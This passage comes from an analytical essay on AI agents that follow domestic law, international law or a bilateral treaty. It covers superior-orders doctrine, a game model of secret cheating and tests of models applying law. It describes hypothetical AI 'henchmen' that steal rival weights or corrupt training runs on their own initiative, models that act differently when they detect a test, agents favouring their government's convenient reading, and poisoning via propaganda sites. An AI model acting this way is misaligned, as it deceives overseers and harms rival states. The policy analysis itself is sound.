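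The first premise fits ordinary statutes better than secret operations. Congress passed the covert action statute openly, but it will never vote on the finding that authorizes corrupting the training run. The president who signs the finding was elected, so the order has some democratic backing, although voters cannot judge a decision they never hear about. The power to breach a treaty has less democratic backing. On Krass's account, Congress has only not forbidden covert actions that breach treaties, and its silence is poor evidence that a supermajority of its members agreed to allow them.

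The second premise leaves open whom the law has authority over. Unlike citizens who voted against the winning side, the engineers at the rival's developer had no vote. Their lack of a vote matters for what a law permits, but not for what it forbids. The residents of an apartment building can vote to ban barbecues on their balconies, and the ban binds those who voted against it, but they cannot vote themselves the right to hold barbecues in the garden next door. Similarly, Congress can forbid its officials to do something without asking anyone abroad, but an American majority does not by itself give those officials a right to ruin a foreign company's work.

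A defender of the sponsor's law could reply that democracies constantly act in ways that affect foreigners who have no vote, by setting tariffs, refusing visas and sometimes fighting wars. But tariffs and visa rules apply at the state's own border, and a war of self-defence needs an attack to justify it, however large the majority in favour. Sabotaging a developer on the rival's territory would need a similar justification.

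The argument does not cover autocracies, and neither O'Keefe and colleagues nor Kolt and colleagues claim that it does. A footnote in the 2025 article quotes the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra's point that Kim Jong-un could use perfect alignment techniques to build AI systems that help him crush dissent and prepare to invade South Korea. Requiring those systems to follow North Korean law would hardly help, because Kim controls that law.

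AI could weaken the first premise even in a democracy. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, expects AI agents to help write, interpret and enforce law, which would be a problem for theories that trace law's legitimacy to its human origins. If an intelligence service's AI agents had drafted the statute that authorized their own operations, a vote by busy legislators might not add much legitimacy. Kolt and colleagues compare the danger to regulatory capture, in which an industry comes to control its regulator, and suggest that humans keep the power to make the most important legal decisions.

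### State consent as the rival ground

International law has no electorate, so its defenders usually say its authority comes from the consent of states. *Treaty-Following AI*, which proposes agents that refuse to breach a chosen treaty, relies on this idea when it describes limits that states "have consented and committed to".

Consent can justify obligations that the democratic argument cannot, because autocracies can consent too. China, Russia and the United States are all parties to the UN Charter. States owe the resulting obligations to one another, so the rival has a claim against the sponsor even though the rival's citizens cannot vote there. Consent also partly answers William Barr's complaint that international law would let foreigners define American law. The US Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2 in July 1945, so an American agent that checked the Charter would be consulting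 a text that elected senators had accepted.

Consent is a weaker ground for customary international law than for treaties. A state can become bound by staying silent while a rule forms, and states that gained independence in the 1960s were held to customary rules that already existed. Consent also comes from governments rather than their peoples, so an autocrat's subjects have no more say in a treaty he signs than in his decrees. Almost no American voter today helped choose the senators who approved the UN Charter in 1945, but the same objection applies to the Constitution, since no living voter chose the people who ratified it.

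Consent gives a much stronger reason to refuse the order to disable the data centre than the order to copy the weights. The United States agreed in writing to the ban on force, but it has avoided accepting the view that any intrusion into a foreign network violates sovereignty. If an American agent refused to copy the weights because France and the African Union hold that view, it would be enforcing a rule its own state has not agreed to.

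### When officials and the agent disagree

By refusing, the AI agent would also overrule elected officials on a point that lawyers dispute, and the officials have the better claim to decide it. States develop international law partly by declaring what they think it is, and an AI agent has no standing to do this for them. The agent's mistakes would spread further than a human lawyer's, because every copy of it would make them.

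The objection is weaker where the law is clear. A president who orders an attack on the data centre was elected, but so were the president and senators who accepted the Charter, and they acted in public under the constitution's procedure for making treaties.

A designer could have the agent refuse clear breaches and otherwise follow its government's publicly stated position. A British agent would copy the weights, but a French one would not. An American agent would have no position to follow, so officials would have to publish one before the agent could act.

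The main reason to require a government to publish its legal position is that publishing can work against its own interests. A government that had called weight theft lawful would find it hard to complain of such theft later. Before corrupting the training run, it would also have to argue openly that secret sabotage is not coercion, and few governments with AI developers of their own would want that argument on record. A secret legal opinion doesn't expose a government to these risks, so the agent should give it much less weight.

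### Unjust laws

A law can be terrible even if a democracy enacted it or a state consented to it. Kolt and colleagues think a well-aligned AI system clearly should not comply with laws that support genocide, slavery or racial discrimination. They are less sure about laws that are merely unfair, such as a tax that mostly hurts a minority too weak to get it repealed. An AI system that chose which laws to follow could make the law less certain and less equal, and eventually erode the rule of law.

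A law-following agent won't refuse an order to do something dreadful if an unjust law permits it. When the law requires something dreadful, the agent will also refuse an order to do the decent thing instead. The American Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, for example, fined federal marshals $1,000 for refusing to arrest people accused of escaping from slavery. If an AI agent in a marshal's office had followed its sponsor's law, it would have refused a sympathetic superior's order to let a captive go.

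Adding international law would not have helped much. In the *Antelope* case of 1825, Chief Justice Marshall called the slave trade contrary to the law of nature. But he held that it did not violate the law of nations, because so many nations had long practised and accepted it, even though the people they enslaved had not consented.

Kolt and colleagues mention the option of aligning AI systems with the universal human rights that international law now recognizes, even where domestic law violates them. This would rule out torture and arbitrary killing even if the sponsor's statutes permitted them. It would add few limits on most of the test orders, since human rights treaties do not protect training runs. It could matter if disabling the data centre endangered the night shift, but governments disagree about whether their human rights duties apply when they act abroad. Human rights therefore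 work best here as a safeguard against the worst acts, which is also the purpose of the narrow core.

Agents might also follow the law too strictly. Civil disobedience has helped to change unjust laws, and Kolt and colleagues warn that AI systems that never resisted the law would create problems. This is a stronger reason to be lenient with a citizen's agent than with a state's. A government that dislikes a statute can ask the legislature to change it. If it wants to change customary law, it can announce its claim and have human officials act on it, as states did when they extended their fishing zones.

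### What a soldier must refuse

Soldiers have long had to choose between their own state's orders and international law. After the Second World War, the defendants at Nuremberg argued that they had followed Hitler's orders, and the judges held that this could reduce a sentence but not excuse the crime. The International Law Commission's *Principles of International Law Recognized in the Charter of the Nürnberg Tribunal* (1950) turned the judgment into general rules. Under Principle II, a person remains responsible for an international crime even if domestic law sets no penalty for it. Principle IV, reprinted in Nuremberg Municipal Museums' *Birth of international criminal law*, holds people responsible for crimes committed under orders, "provided a moral choice was in fact possible".

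The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, is slightly more lenient. According to *Superior orders and the International Criminal Court*, Article 33 excuses a subordinate only if he had a legal duty to obey, he did not know that the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. CJAD's *Manifestly unlawful order* quotes the article's next paragraph, which makes any order to commit genocide or crimes against humanity manifestly unlawful. That leaves room for the excuse mainly in less obvious war crimes, such as shelling a building that a soldier wrongly believed he could lawfully attack.

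The wording was a compromise. According to the Lieber Institute's *Al Hassan Symposium*, one camp at the negotiations held that orders could never excuse an international crime. The court first dealt with the defence in the case of Al Hassan, a member of the Islamic police in Timbuktu whom it convicted in 2024. About three pages of the judgment cover the defence.

In 1956, Israeli border police shot dead dozens of Arab villagers in Kafr Qasim who were coming home from work after the start of a curfew they had not heard about. An Israeli military court later gave the best-known description of a manifestly unlawful order, writing that such an order has a black flag flying over it. An AI agent should be able to recognize orders like the one the police followed without settling any hard question of law.

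Principle II makes the core well suited to an AI agent, because a state can legalize sabotage under its own law but cannot pass a statute that removes anyone's responsibility for genocide. The core also follows from the proposal, by O'Keefe and colleagues among others, to give AI agents the duties of a human in the same position. Those duties exclude most of international law but include international criminal law, which binds people directly.

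Designers would have to state the core explicitly and test for it. A model trained only on examples of lawful operations might learn the ban on killing civilians with an exception for urgent missions.

### Whether a machine needs the soldier's excuses

Armies differ on which orders a soldier may disobey. In *The Duty to Take Precautions in Hostilities, and the Disobeying of Orders*, Grimal and Pollard (2021) report that an American soldier may disobey only a clearly unlawful order, while a German soldier may also disobey one that violates human dignity or serves no military purpose. Grimal and Pollard think the duty to disobey manifestly unlawful orders already extends to increasingly autonomous machines.

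But Grimal and Pollard advise against just copying the soldier's duty, because a machine might do better. They propose several separate checks, including one for human failings such as revenge, so that the machine could reject even a lawful order that a commander gave in anger. They compare this to the system that stops a pilot from stalling an aircraft, though they acknowledge in a footnote that a faulty system of this type led to the grounding of every Boeing 737 Max in 2019. A machine that assesses its commander's motives could go wrong in much the same way, and an official whose lawful order it rejected would have good reason to complain.

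The law excuses some obedient soldiers because they are human. Vallini (2026), in *Ordine guidance, ordine coercion*, argues that an order never justifies a crime, but may excuse the person who obeyed it if they were mistaken about the facts or the law, or acted under duress. He pays particular attention to obedience that has become instinctive.

Few of these excuses suit an AI agent. It can read the Geneva Conventions in seconds, so it has less excuse for mistakes of law, and no one can threaten it with execution. It can still be wrong about the facts, especially if the service controls everything it sees. A model trained by its developer to follow instructions closely resembles a soldier who obeys by instinct. But if that training led the model to take part in a massacre, the sensible response would be to retrain it and investigate the people who trained it.

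### Why soldiers do not answer for the war itself

Shooting prisoners is a war crime, but a soldier ordinarily commits no crime merely by fighting in an unlawful war. In the High Command trial of 1948, American judges at Nuremberg acquitted senior German commanders of waging aggressive war because they had not shaped the policy, though the judges convicted most of them of other crimes. The International Criminal Court's *Rome Statute* (1998) now limits the crime of aggression to leaders and requires the act to be a "manifest violation" of the UN Charter, a threshold that damaging one data centre might not reach.

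Several reasons support treating soldiers this way. A private can see that the man in front of her has surrendered, but she cannot see the intelligence reports that supposedly justify the war. If she refuses to fight, she may go to prison. If fighting were a crime, she would have less reason to spare prisoners, since she would already be a criminal. An army in which every soldier decided whether the war was lawful could not function, and elected leaders would not control it.

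The threat of prison is irrelevant to an AI agent, and a designer can build an agent that spares prisoners whether or not the war is lawful. Ignorance is also a weaker excuse for an agent. To see that order 3 breaches the Charter, it needs to know only that the two states are at peace, that no attack is under way or imminent, and that neither the rival nor the Security Council has agreed. But if officials lied to it about an imminent attack, it would have the same excuse as the private.

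The concern about control does apply to machines, and may be stronger for them. One private's refusal hardly affects a war, but if the same model runs in every unit, its refusal could decide whether the country fights at all, perhaps in a war of self-defence that the model has wrongly classed as aggression. Yet this power to stop a war also weakens the case for exempting the model. The law holds leaders responsible for aggression partly because they can prevent it, and agents that carry out most of an attack could prevent it too.

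So there is a case for including some uses of force in the core without letting the agent decide when the country may go to war. Before starting an armed attack on another state, the agent could require a senior official to state in writing which legal basis applied: self-defence, Security Council authorization or the other state's consent. It would accept any answer that was not plainly false, so an official could still invent a threat, but she would have to sign the claim. Before the raid on Venezuela, this requirement would have made somebody address the Charter's ban on force.

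Even without this addition, the core might stop some versions of order 3. If the sponsoring state used missiles, many lawyers would say the first one started an armed conflict. Deliberately hitting a civilian building full of technicians would then be an obvious war crime, but switching off the cooling in an empty hall would not.

### A rival with no such limits

The rival may accept no limits, even if the sponsoring state does. Its AI henchmen could be stealing weights while the sponsor's agents are still checking treaties. At the end of their 2025 article, O'Keefe and colleagues raise a related concern, which they think may be the most significant objection to their proposal. Proving that an agent follows the law could slow the government's adoption of AI, though they expect careful design can deal with this.

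How much a state would lose depends on the rule. If its agents refuse to commit genocide or shoot prisoners, the state loses nothing that would help it win an AI race, and soldiers must already obey these limits even when the enemy does not. Requiring agents to obey all of international law as well would rule out the attack on the data centre and perhaps the other two operations abroad. If agents had to obey every applicable law, the state would lose most of its foreign intelligence while its rival kept its own, and no government is likely to accept that.

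If the rival struck first, an agent that followed international law could still help with lawful countermeasures or self-defence. But it would need evidence of who was responsible, which covert attackers try hard not to leave. Waiting for that evidence puts a state at a disadvantage against a state that acts without it.

The disadvantage may be smaller than it looks for order 3. The rival could respond by attacking the sponsor's own data centres, which nobody can yet defend reliably, so an agent that refused might save its state from losing more than it gained. For now, the president could also order human officers to carry out the attack if the agent refused.

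A government might instead refuse to deploy an agent with limits it dislikes. After the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, OpenAI took on classified defence work under terms it had negotiated, as Contrario ICL's *Code of War* (2026) describes. A state could also download an open model and train the limits out of it. Even if one agent would have refused all three operations abroad, the service could still carry them out with another agent.

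This means that designers should consider how likely a state is to accept a rule as well as how much the rule forbids. The chance of an objection isn't enough reason to drop a limit, since a government can object to any limit. The narrow core is probably the most likely to be accepted, because governments already demand the same of their soldiers.

### Who could impose each rule

The sponsoring state's legislature could impose any of these rules on the state's agencies. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest testing government AI agents before deployment and even building the requirement into hardware, much as iPhones control which apps a user can install. Congress could require the government to run AI agents only on chips that block uncertified agents. The certificate could cover American law alone, or the UN Charter as well. The legislature could later relax the requirement.

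A developer could train any of the rules into its model, but its customers would want different ones. A company that sells to the public in many countries may want its agents to obey every local law it could be sued under, while a defence ministry will want its agents to obey only its own state's law. A Contrario ICL warns that contracts between governments and companies are starting to displace treaties and custom as the source of rules on the use of force. A developer that insisted on the Charter would at least hold its customer to an obligation the customer had accepted, which is easier to defend than imposing the developer's own values.

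The rival has little influence over an agent that breaks into its networks, but other states have some over the companies that build such agents. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that middle powers could require AI agents to meet certain standards before entering their markets. This might lead a developer to build international law or the core into its agents for all customers. Such a requirement would be less likely to affect a model that an intelligence service had trained for itself.

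Courts could do less. O'Keefe and colleagues propose that judges set aside government directives that come from AI henchmen, just as a victim of fraud can cancel a contract. That would work for an unlawful benefits decision, but it would not bring back stolen weights. A German court could enforce the ban on force through the constitution, while an American court would probably decline to enforce it. The International Court of Justice could order the sponsoring state to stop and pay reparation, but it would normally leave the agent's design to the state.

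The narrow core is the only one of these limits that international criminal courts could help enforce. They can try the person who gave the order, though not the AI agent, and under Principle III of the Nuremberg principles even a head of state is not exempt. The United States, China and Russia have not joined the International Criminal Court, so their officials have less to fear from it. Still, an official who had the core removed from an agent before ordering a massacre might be easier to convict than one who relied on soldiers, because the removal would suggest that she expected the agent to refuse.

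## AI agents bound by a treaty between rivals

All five rules limit one state's agents while its rival may go on building henchmen. The two states could instead agree to limit both sides' agents. In 2022 O'Keefe argued that lawless AI agents would make such agreements harder to reach, because states and companies can act only through their agents. If a government cannot show that its agents will keep a promise, its rival has little reason to rely on that promise.

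O'Keefe's post *Law-Following AI 3* describes two companies, X and Y, that are both close to building artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people at most tasks. They consider splitting the profits if both take minimum safety measures, so that neither has to race. X worries that Y will build an agent to maximize the value of Y's shares. That agent could create a second one to secretly earn money and post cheques straight to Y's shareholders. The money would never pass through Y, so X would struggle to claim its share even if it found out. The agent might also corrupt the courts in Y's favour. X will therefore probably reject the deal, even if Y's managers sincerely mean to honour it.

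O'Keefe thinks X might accept if the deal included further terms. Every advanced agent that either company trained or used would follow the law, and a neutral inspector sworn to confidentiality could check this. Each company would tell its agents to assume that the agreement was binding and to give it full effect. Neither would use AI against the other in a legal dispute unless both had equal access to it. The agents would accept the stricter reading wherever the agreement was ambiguous. O'Keefe admits that the result would probably still have gaps.

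Telling the agents to treat the agreement as binding matters even more for states than for companies. Companies X and Y can sue each other for breach of contract, but two rival states may have no court that both accept. An agent that followed only its own state's law might also ignore an agreement that the legislature had never put into domestic law.

When a reader of the post asked whose law an AI should follow, O'Keefe replied that people would have to settle questions of jurisdiction and choice of law, and that he did not think they were close to doing so. A treaty avoids part of this problem because the two states choose one text for both sides' agents to check.

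### A designated treaty

Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi developed this idea in their 2025 working paper, *Treaty-Following AI*. They are especially worried about breaches that nobody ordered. A henchman might steal the rival's weights on its own initiative to help its principal. The rival could not tell whether the government had ordered the theft, and would probably assume it had. So a government that used henchmen would find it hard to prove that it intended to keep its promises, even if it did.

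Two rivals could also ban by treaty the copying of model weights and the corruption of training runs, whose legality under customary international law is disputed. The treaty could ban attacks on data centres too, and require both states to test new models before using them. The sponsoring state's agent would then refuse all four test orders, whatever its government thought about how sovereignty applies to computer networks. It could still carry out other espionage, unlike an agent that obeyed every applicable law.

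The treaty could be much more detailed than most, because an agent can read a very long text quickly. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest it could set separate rules for particular military bases, undersea cables or data centres. They also warn that a longer text can contain more contradictions, and that diplomats may lack the time or will to negotiate it.

The states would have to decide which agents the treaty covered. If it covered only the intelligence service's agents, a government could get around the treaty by using another department's agents instead. If it covered every agent on a state's territory, the government would have to regulate private companies as well.

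### How the agent checks an order

Maas and Olasunkanmi describe one possible design, based on reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer or act. The agent would go through some or all of these steps:

1. It looks for possible treaty problems in the goal it has received and in its plan for reaching that goal.
2. It finds the provision that the plan might breach and considers the plausible readings of it.
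3. If the text is unclear, it consults other relevant international law or the rulings of a tribunal attached to the treaty, and ranks the readings.
4. It estimates how likely the plan is to breach the treaty, and compares this with an accepted level of legal risk.
5. If the risk is too high, it refuses and may suggest another plan. Otherwise it can go ahead.

Suppose the treaty bans "interference" with the other side's training runs but allows espionage. The service asks its agent to find out how far the rival's latest run has got. The agent could get a progress report by installing software on a machine that helps to control the run, and it estimates a 15 per cent chance that this counts as interference. The agent installs the software if the accepted risk is 20 per cent, but looks for the report elsewhere if it is 5 per cent.

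The treaty or the tribunal could set the accepted level of risk. Even a low risk per action adds up when an agent takes many actions. If an agent took a hundred actions that each carried an independent 5 per cent risk of a breach, it would almost certainly breach the treaty at least once. The states would therefore need to limit the total risk as well as the risk of each action.

Checking every action this thoroughly could be slow and expensive. An agent could save the full check for doubtful cases, just as people who obey the law don't call a lawyer before every decision. It could also reuse the reasoning of other agents that have faced the same question.

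Maas and Olasunkanmi treat the treaty's text as a technical limit on what the agent may do, without claiming that the treaty binds the agent as a legal person. This avoids having to give machines a new legal status, but it leaves a possible loophole. An agent might reason that treaties bind only states, that it isn't a state, and that it may therefore copy the weights. The parties could close the loophole by naming the agents that the treaty covers and accepting responsibility for what they do.

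Several agents working together could also breach a treaty even if none of them seemed to breach it alone. One might write a program that alters training data, a second might obtain a password, and a third might deliver a file. Each could conclude that its own part was lawful, so at least one of them would have to check the whole operation.

### Why not all of international law?

Maas and Olasunkanmi focus on a treaty written specially for AI agents because it is the easier case, and they leave agents that follow all of international law to later work. Agents that cannot follow a text designed for them are unlikely to manage older treaties and unwritten custom. A treaty they can follow would be useful even if the effort to make them follow all of international law failed.

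The rest of international law would still affect how the agent read the treaty. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a reader must take account of other relevant rules that apply between the parties. An agent interpreting a vague ban on "hostile intrusion" might have to consider the dispute over sovereignty after all. Careful drafting would make this less common.

A narrow treaty also leaves gaps. If it banned only the theft of weights, a treaty-following agent could still disable the data centre unless some other rule forbade it. The treaty would therefore have to supplement the sponsor's law and the narrow core rather than replace them.

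### Questions the treaty would have to answer

Dualist states, where treaties need domestic legislation to take effect, could have their agents follow either the treaty or the implementing statute. Maas and Olasunkanmi think agents could often follow the treaty directly, because it would serve only as a standard for their behaviour. Another reason to prefer the treaty is that a legislature could loosen the statute by itself, while changing the treaty's text would require the rival's agreement.

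A state sometimes joins a treaty with a reservation, which excludes or changes a provision for that state. An agent could handle this if it knew which version of the provision applied. The political problem is harder, because few governments would want their own agents to refuse operations that a reservation allowed the rival's agents to carry out.

States would also have to decide when a party could withdraw, a question Maas and Olasunkanmi leave open. An agent that accepted an official's word that its state had left the treaty would be easy to fool. It would be safer for the agent to keep following the treaty until it could confirm that the rival had received formal notice and that any notice period had ended. Otherwise a government could declare its withdrawal in secret and use the agent to cheat.

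The two sides' agents might also read the same provision differently. A neutral judge looks for the best reading, while a government's lawyer often looks for a defensible one that helps the government. Maas and Olasunkanmi doubt that a state would deploy an agent that ignored the state's interests when choosing between defensible readings. Small differences might not matter, but a disagreement over whether corrupting training data counts as a cyberattack could ruin the treaty.

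One proposal is a tribunal that could decide hypothetical cases before real ones arose, so that both sides' agents had rulings to follow. A state that disliked the rulings might withdraw. O'Keefe's rule that the agents accept the stricter reading of the treaty would be simpler, though it would sometimes stop them from doing things both governments had meant to allow.

### How secrecy changes the incentive to cheat

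A simple game shows why it matters that agents refuse secret breaches. In each period, two states choose to restrain their AI programmes as agreed or to race. Each state gets 3 if both restrain their programmes and 2 if both race. If one cheats by racing alone, it gets 4 and the other gets less than 2.

If a state cheats, its rival does not detect it for d periods. Both states then race permanently. The discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, measures how much a state values the future. If δ is 0.9, a benefit in the next period is worth 90 per cent as much as the same benefit now.

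A state that always restrains gets 3 in every period, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. A state that cheats gets 4 for d periods and 2 in every later period:

Value of cheating = [4(1 − δ^d) + 2δ^d]/(1 − δ) = (4 − 2δ^d)/(1 − δ)

Restraint is at least as good as cheating if 3 ≥ 4 − 2δ^d, which simplifies to δ^d ≥ 1/2. When δ is 0.9, restraint is worth 30, and the value of cheating depends on how long it stays hidden:

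| Periods unseen (d) | δ^d | Value of cheating | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 20.0 | Restrain |
| 1 | 0.90 | 22.0 | Restrain |
| 3 | 0.73 | 25.4 | Restrain |
| 6 | 0.53 | 29.4 | Restrain |
| 7 | 0.48 | 30.4 | Cheat |
| 12 | 0.28 | 34.4 | Cheat |

So a state benefits from restraint only if the other side would discover its cheating within six periods. A less patient state, with a δ of 0.8, would restrain itself only if discovery took three periods or fewer.

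If a state's agents refuse to breach the treaty secretly, the state can start racing only by withdrawing openly. The rival then learns of the decision at once, so d is close to 0. Withdrawal is worth about 20 to the state, or 22 if the rival needs one period to restart its programme, while restraint is worth 30. A notice period helps keep d low by giving the rival time to prepare.

AI agents that refuse to violate a treaty can help even a government that would never cheat. If its rival expected it to cheat, the rival would race, and the government's best response would be to race too. Each state would then get a payoff of 20 instead of 30. The agents' refusals could make it possible to avoid the race, even though they may look like a handicap in one.

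### What the game assumes

The most important assumption is that neither state can secretly swap in agents that do not follow the treaty. If a state can do this, d becomes the time the other state takes to discover the swap. Suppose δ is 0.9 and a breach would stay hidden for 12 periods. Restraint is still the better choice if inspectors can discover a swap within 4 periods, because 0.9^4 is about 0.66, but not if they need 10, because 0.9^10 is about 0.35. Treaty-following agents therefore help only if it is easier to check which agents a state is running than to detect a breach.

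The game also assumes that the state cannot use people to cheat. An intelligence service whose agent refused to copy the weights could give the job to human hackers, and d would again depend on how well the hackers hid their work. This matters less if AI agents take over work that people can no longer do fast enough.

The result would change if cheating gave a state a decisive lead. The game assumes that a cheater's payoff falls to 2 once the other side finds out. If the head start left the cheater with 3 or more in every later period, a state would gain by cheating whenever it could stay hidden for even one period, however patient it was. A state confident of winning an open race might also expect more than 3, and so would withdraw openly, which would give its agents no reason to object. People who expect the first advanced AI to give its owner lasting dominance therefore have little reason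 to be reassured by the game.

The agents also have to recognize breaches, and the treaty has to ban the actions that matter. Finally, states in the game race only after real cheating. In practice, a developer's training run might fail because of an ordinary bug, and its government might blame sabotage. Treaty-following agents would make this mistake less likely only if the government believed the other side was using them.

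### Checking for a secret swap

A state could hide a data centre full of agents that would break the treaty on its orders, or use agents that a private company supposedly controlled. Maas and Olasunkanmi think large data centres would be hard to hide, because other states could look for their power use or spy on them. Inspectors might also confirm that an agent's weights matched those of an approved model. States could also require every agent to connect regularly to a certified server, which would check a random sample of its legal decisions.

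Arms control inspectors have solved similar problems for missiles. The treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) explain in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that inspectors could tell the two apart by measuring the neutrons each gave off. They argue that AI has no comparable test. Researchers are learning to read the inner workings of models, but their methods cannot yet produce evidence that all experts would accept.

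Checking that an agent's weights match an approved copy is the easier task. A match would show that the state was running the approved agent, but not that the agent would keep to the treaty under pressure. Some models behave differently when they detect a test. Developers also release new models often, and inspectors would have to approve each one.

Inspection is risky for the state that allows it, because an inspector with access to the weights might steal them. Maas and Olasunkanmi hope that treaty-following agents would reduce the need for intrusive inspections, but the agents seem to require a new kind of inspection. For now, no government could be confident that its rival had not swapped the treaty-following agents for others.

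### Whether AI can apply international law

Even an honest state needs agents that understand the treaty. In the Philip C. Jessup competition, student teams argue an imaginary case as if before the International Court of Justice. According to ILSA's *From Bench Briefs to Bots* (2025), the organizers engaged two researchers to test how well AI could do. For *GenAI as an International Lawyer*, Charlotin and Ridi (2025) had Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o write ten memorials, the competition's written arguments, with very little human help. The organizers mixed them in with the students' memorials, and the judges did not know which were which.

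The AI memorials received average to superior scores, and a few were nearly perfect, but the judges also noted factual errors, invented citations and shallow legal analysis. The results are impressive, but moot court judges reward skill in arguing for a client. A treaty-following agent must sometimes conclude that its client is wrong, and an agent that could argue well for either side might be very good at finding excuses for its client to break the treaty.

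In *Large Language Models and International Law*, Deeks and Hollis (2025) tested whether ChatGPT and Meta AI could identify customary international law. ChatGPT correctly identified the ban on torture as custom, and correctly answered that custom does not forbid the death penalty, since many states still use it. It did worse when they asked for evidence. It stated that Australia had objected to Peru's claim to a 200-nautical-mile territorial sea, then replied that it could find no objection. It also described the views of several African, Asian and Latin American states on state responsibility, but cited only a report on the equality of gay, lesbian, bisexual and transgender people in Africa, which contained no evidence of those views.

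When Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT how it identified custom, it described the standard method of looking for state practice and *opinio juris*. They concluded that it had only simulated this method and had not reviewed the evidence as a human lawyer would. They relied partly on ChatGPT's own explanation of how it works, which may be inaccurate, but the bad citations support the same conclusion. An agent that could open and check its sources would probably avoid some of these mistakes. The results still support starting with a written treaty, because custom requires an agent to find the rule as well as apply it.

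Models have done better when researchers gave them the law to apply. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2026) gave GPT-4o a simulated war crimes appeal that 31 American federal judges had decided in an earlier study. They varied whether the defendant seemed sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. GPT-4o followed precedent and ignored sympathy for the defendant, which had influenced the judges. According to their follow-up, *Silicon Formalism* (2026), other leading models behaved similarly.

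Human judges may also set a lower standard than expected. *Silicon Formalism* discusses an experiment in which judges decided which American state's law governed an accident. One state used the law of the place where the accident happened, while the other gave more weight to where both parties lived. The judges paid little attention to this difference. Still, even if sympathy for a stranger doesn't affect a model's decisions, the interests of the government it works for might.

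*The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment that used 322 prompts to ask eight models for help violating the law of war, for example by targeting civilians. Most models refused more than 90 per cent of the prompts. But these requests were fairly obvious violations, and an order to alter a few files in a foreign data centre might look less suspicious.

*WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 more complicated military scenarios. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest legal compliance score, 92 per cent, while a small Llama model scored 31 per cent. Gemini 3.1 Pro refused slightly more requests than Claude but scored only 85 per cent on those it answered, so counting refusals is a poor way to measure whether an agent follows the law. The best models sometimes misjudged proportionality when an attack had several competing aims.

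Treaty interpretation also depends on the ordinary meaning of words. *Prompting from the bench* (2025) found that models' judgments of ordinary meaning were not robust and agreed at best moderately with those of human respondents. Treaty drafters could reduce this problem by defining important terms, such as "training run", but they cannot define every word.

*Mind The Gap* (2026) makes a more basic objection to treaty-following AI. A language model predicts the next piece of text and does not weigh legal risk as a human judge does, so it cannot really "reflect" on whether an action is legal. Maas and Olasunkanmi consider a practical answer, which is that states could test an agent until satisfied that it reliably reaches acceptable conclusions, whatever process produces them. People cannot read a human judge's mind either, and they trust judges partly because their decisions are consistent.

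This answer seems right about what states need, but it makes the testing more important. A model's written reasoning may not show how it reached its decision, and a model trained to please its users may favour legal interpretations that suit its government. Inspectors therefore could not rely on an agent's explanation of why it had obeyed an order.

A hostile state could also try to mislead agents about the law. Deeks and Hollis worry that governments will publish large amounts of misleading material in the hope that models learn from it. Maas and Olasunkanmi point to the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian sites and accounts that published as many as 10,000 articles a day. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated false claims from such material at least a third of the time. A state could use the same method to spread false accounts of how the parties had applied a treaty. The agents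 would be safer if they consulted only a record that both states had approved.

Most of these experiments used models that newer ones have since surpassed, and the newer models would probably make fewer legal mistakes. But the experiments did not test whether an agent on a long secret mission would refuse an order because it breached a treaty, when the breach would help the agent's own state. A treaty between rivals would depend most on that refusal.

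### Agreements in late 2026

As of early December 2026, the United States and China had no binding treaty limiting their AI agents. At a September summit in Washington, they agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to hold an AI dialogue in November. *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (Wu, 2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the White House statement, which described the dialogue as a chance "to exchange views on risks and benefits".

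The two presidents went slightly further in Shenzhen in November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that they agreed people should remain involved in major military decisions that use AI, but that neither government explained how this would work. Joe Biden and Xi had made a similar political commitment about nuclear weapons in 2024.

The Council of Europe's convention on AI and human rights is a treaty that binds the states that ratify it. According to LexBlog, it needs five ratifications, including three from Council members, to take effect. The United States signed it in 2024, but China was not among the original signatories. The convention does not mention model weights or training runs, and its national security exemption would cover much of an intelligence service's work.

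Arms control more generally is in poor shape. New START, the treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear warheads, expired in February 2026. According to Just Security, more than 300 experts and 90 organizations called for an international agreement on red lines for AI by the end of 2026. Less than a month before that deadline, governments had not reached one.

States might not need a formal treaty to begin. Maas and Olasunkanmi suggest that two governments could sign a non-binding statement and build agents that treat it as binding. The United States and China could start with the commitment from Shenzhen and design their military agents to refuse any major action that a human officer had not approved. They would first have to agree on which actions were major, and each would want a way to check the other's agents.
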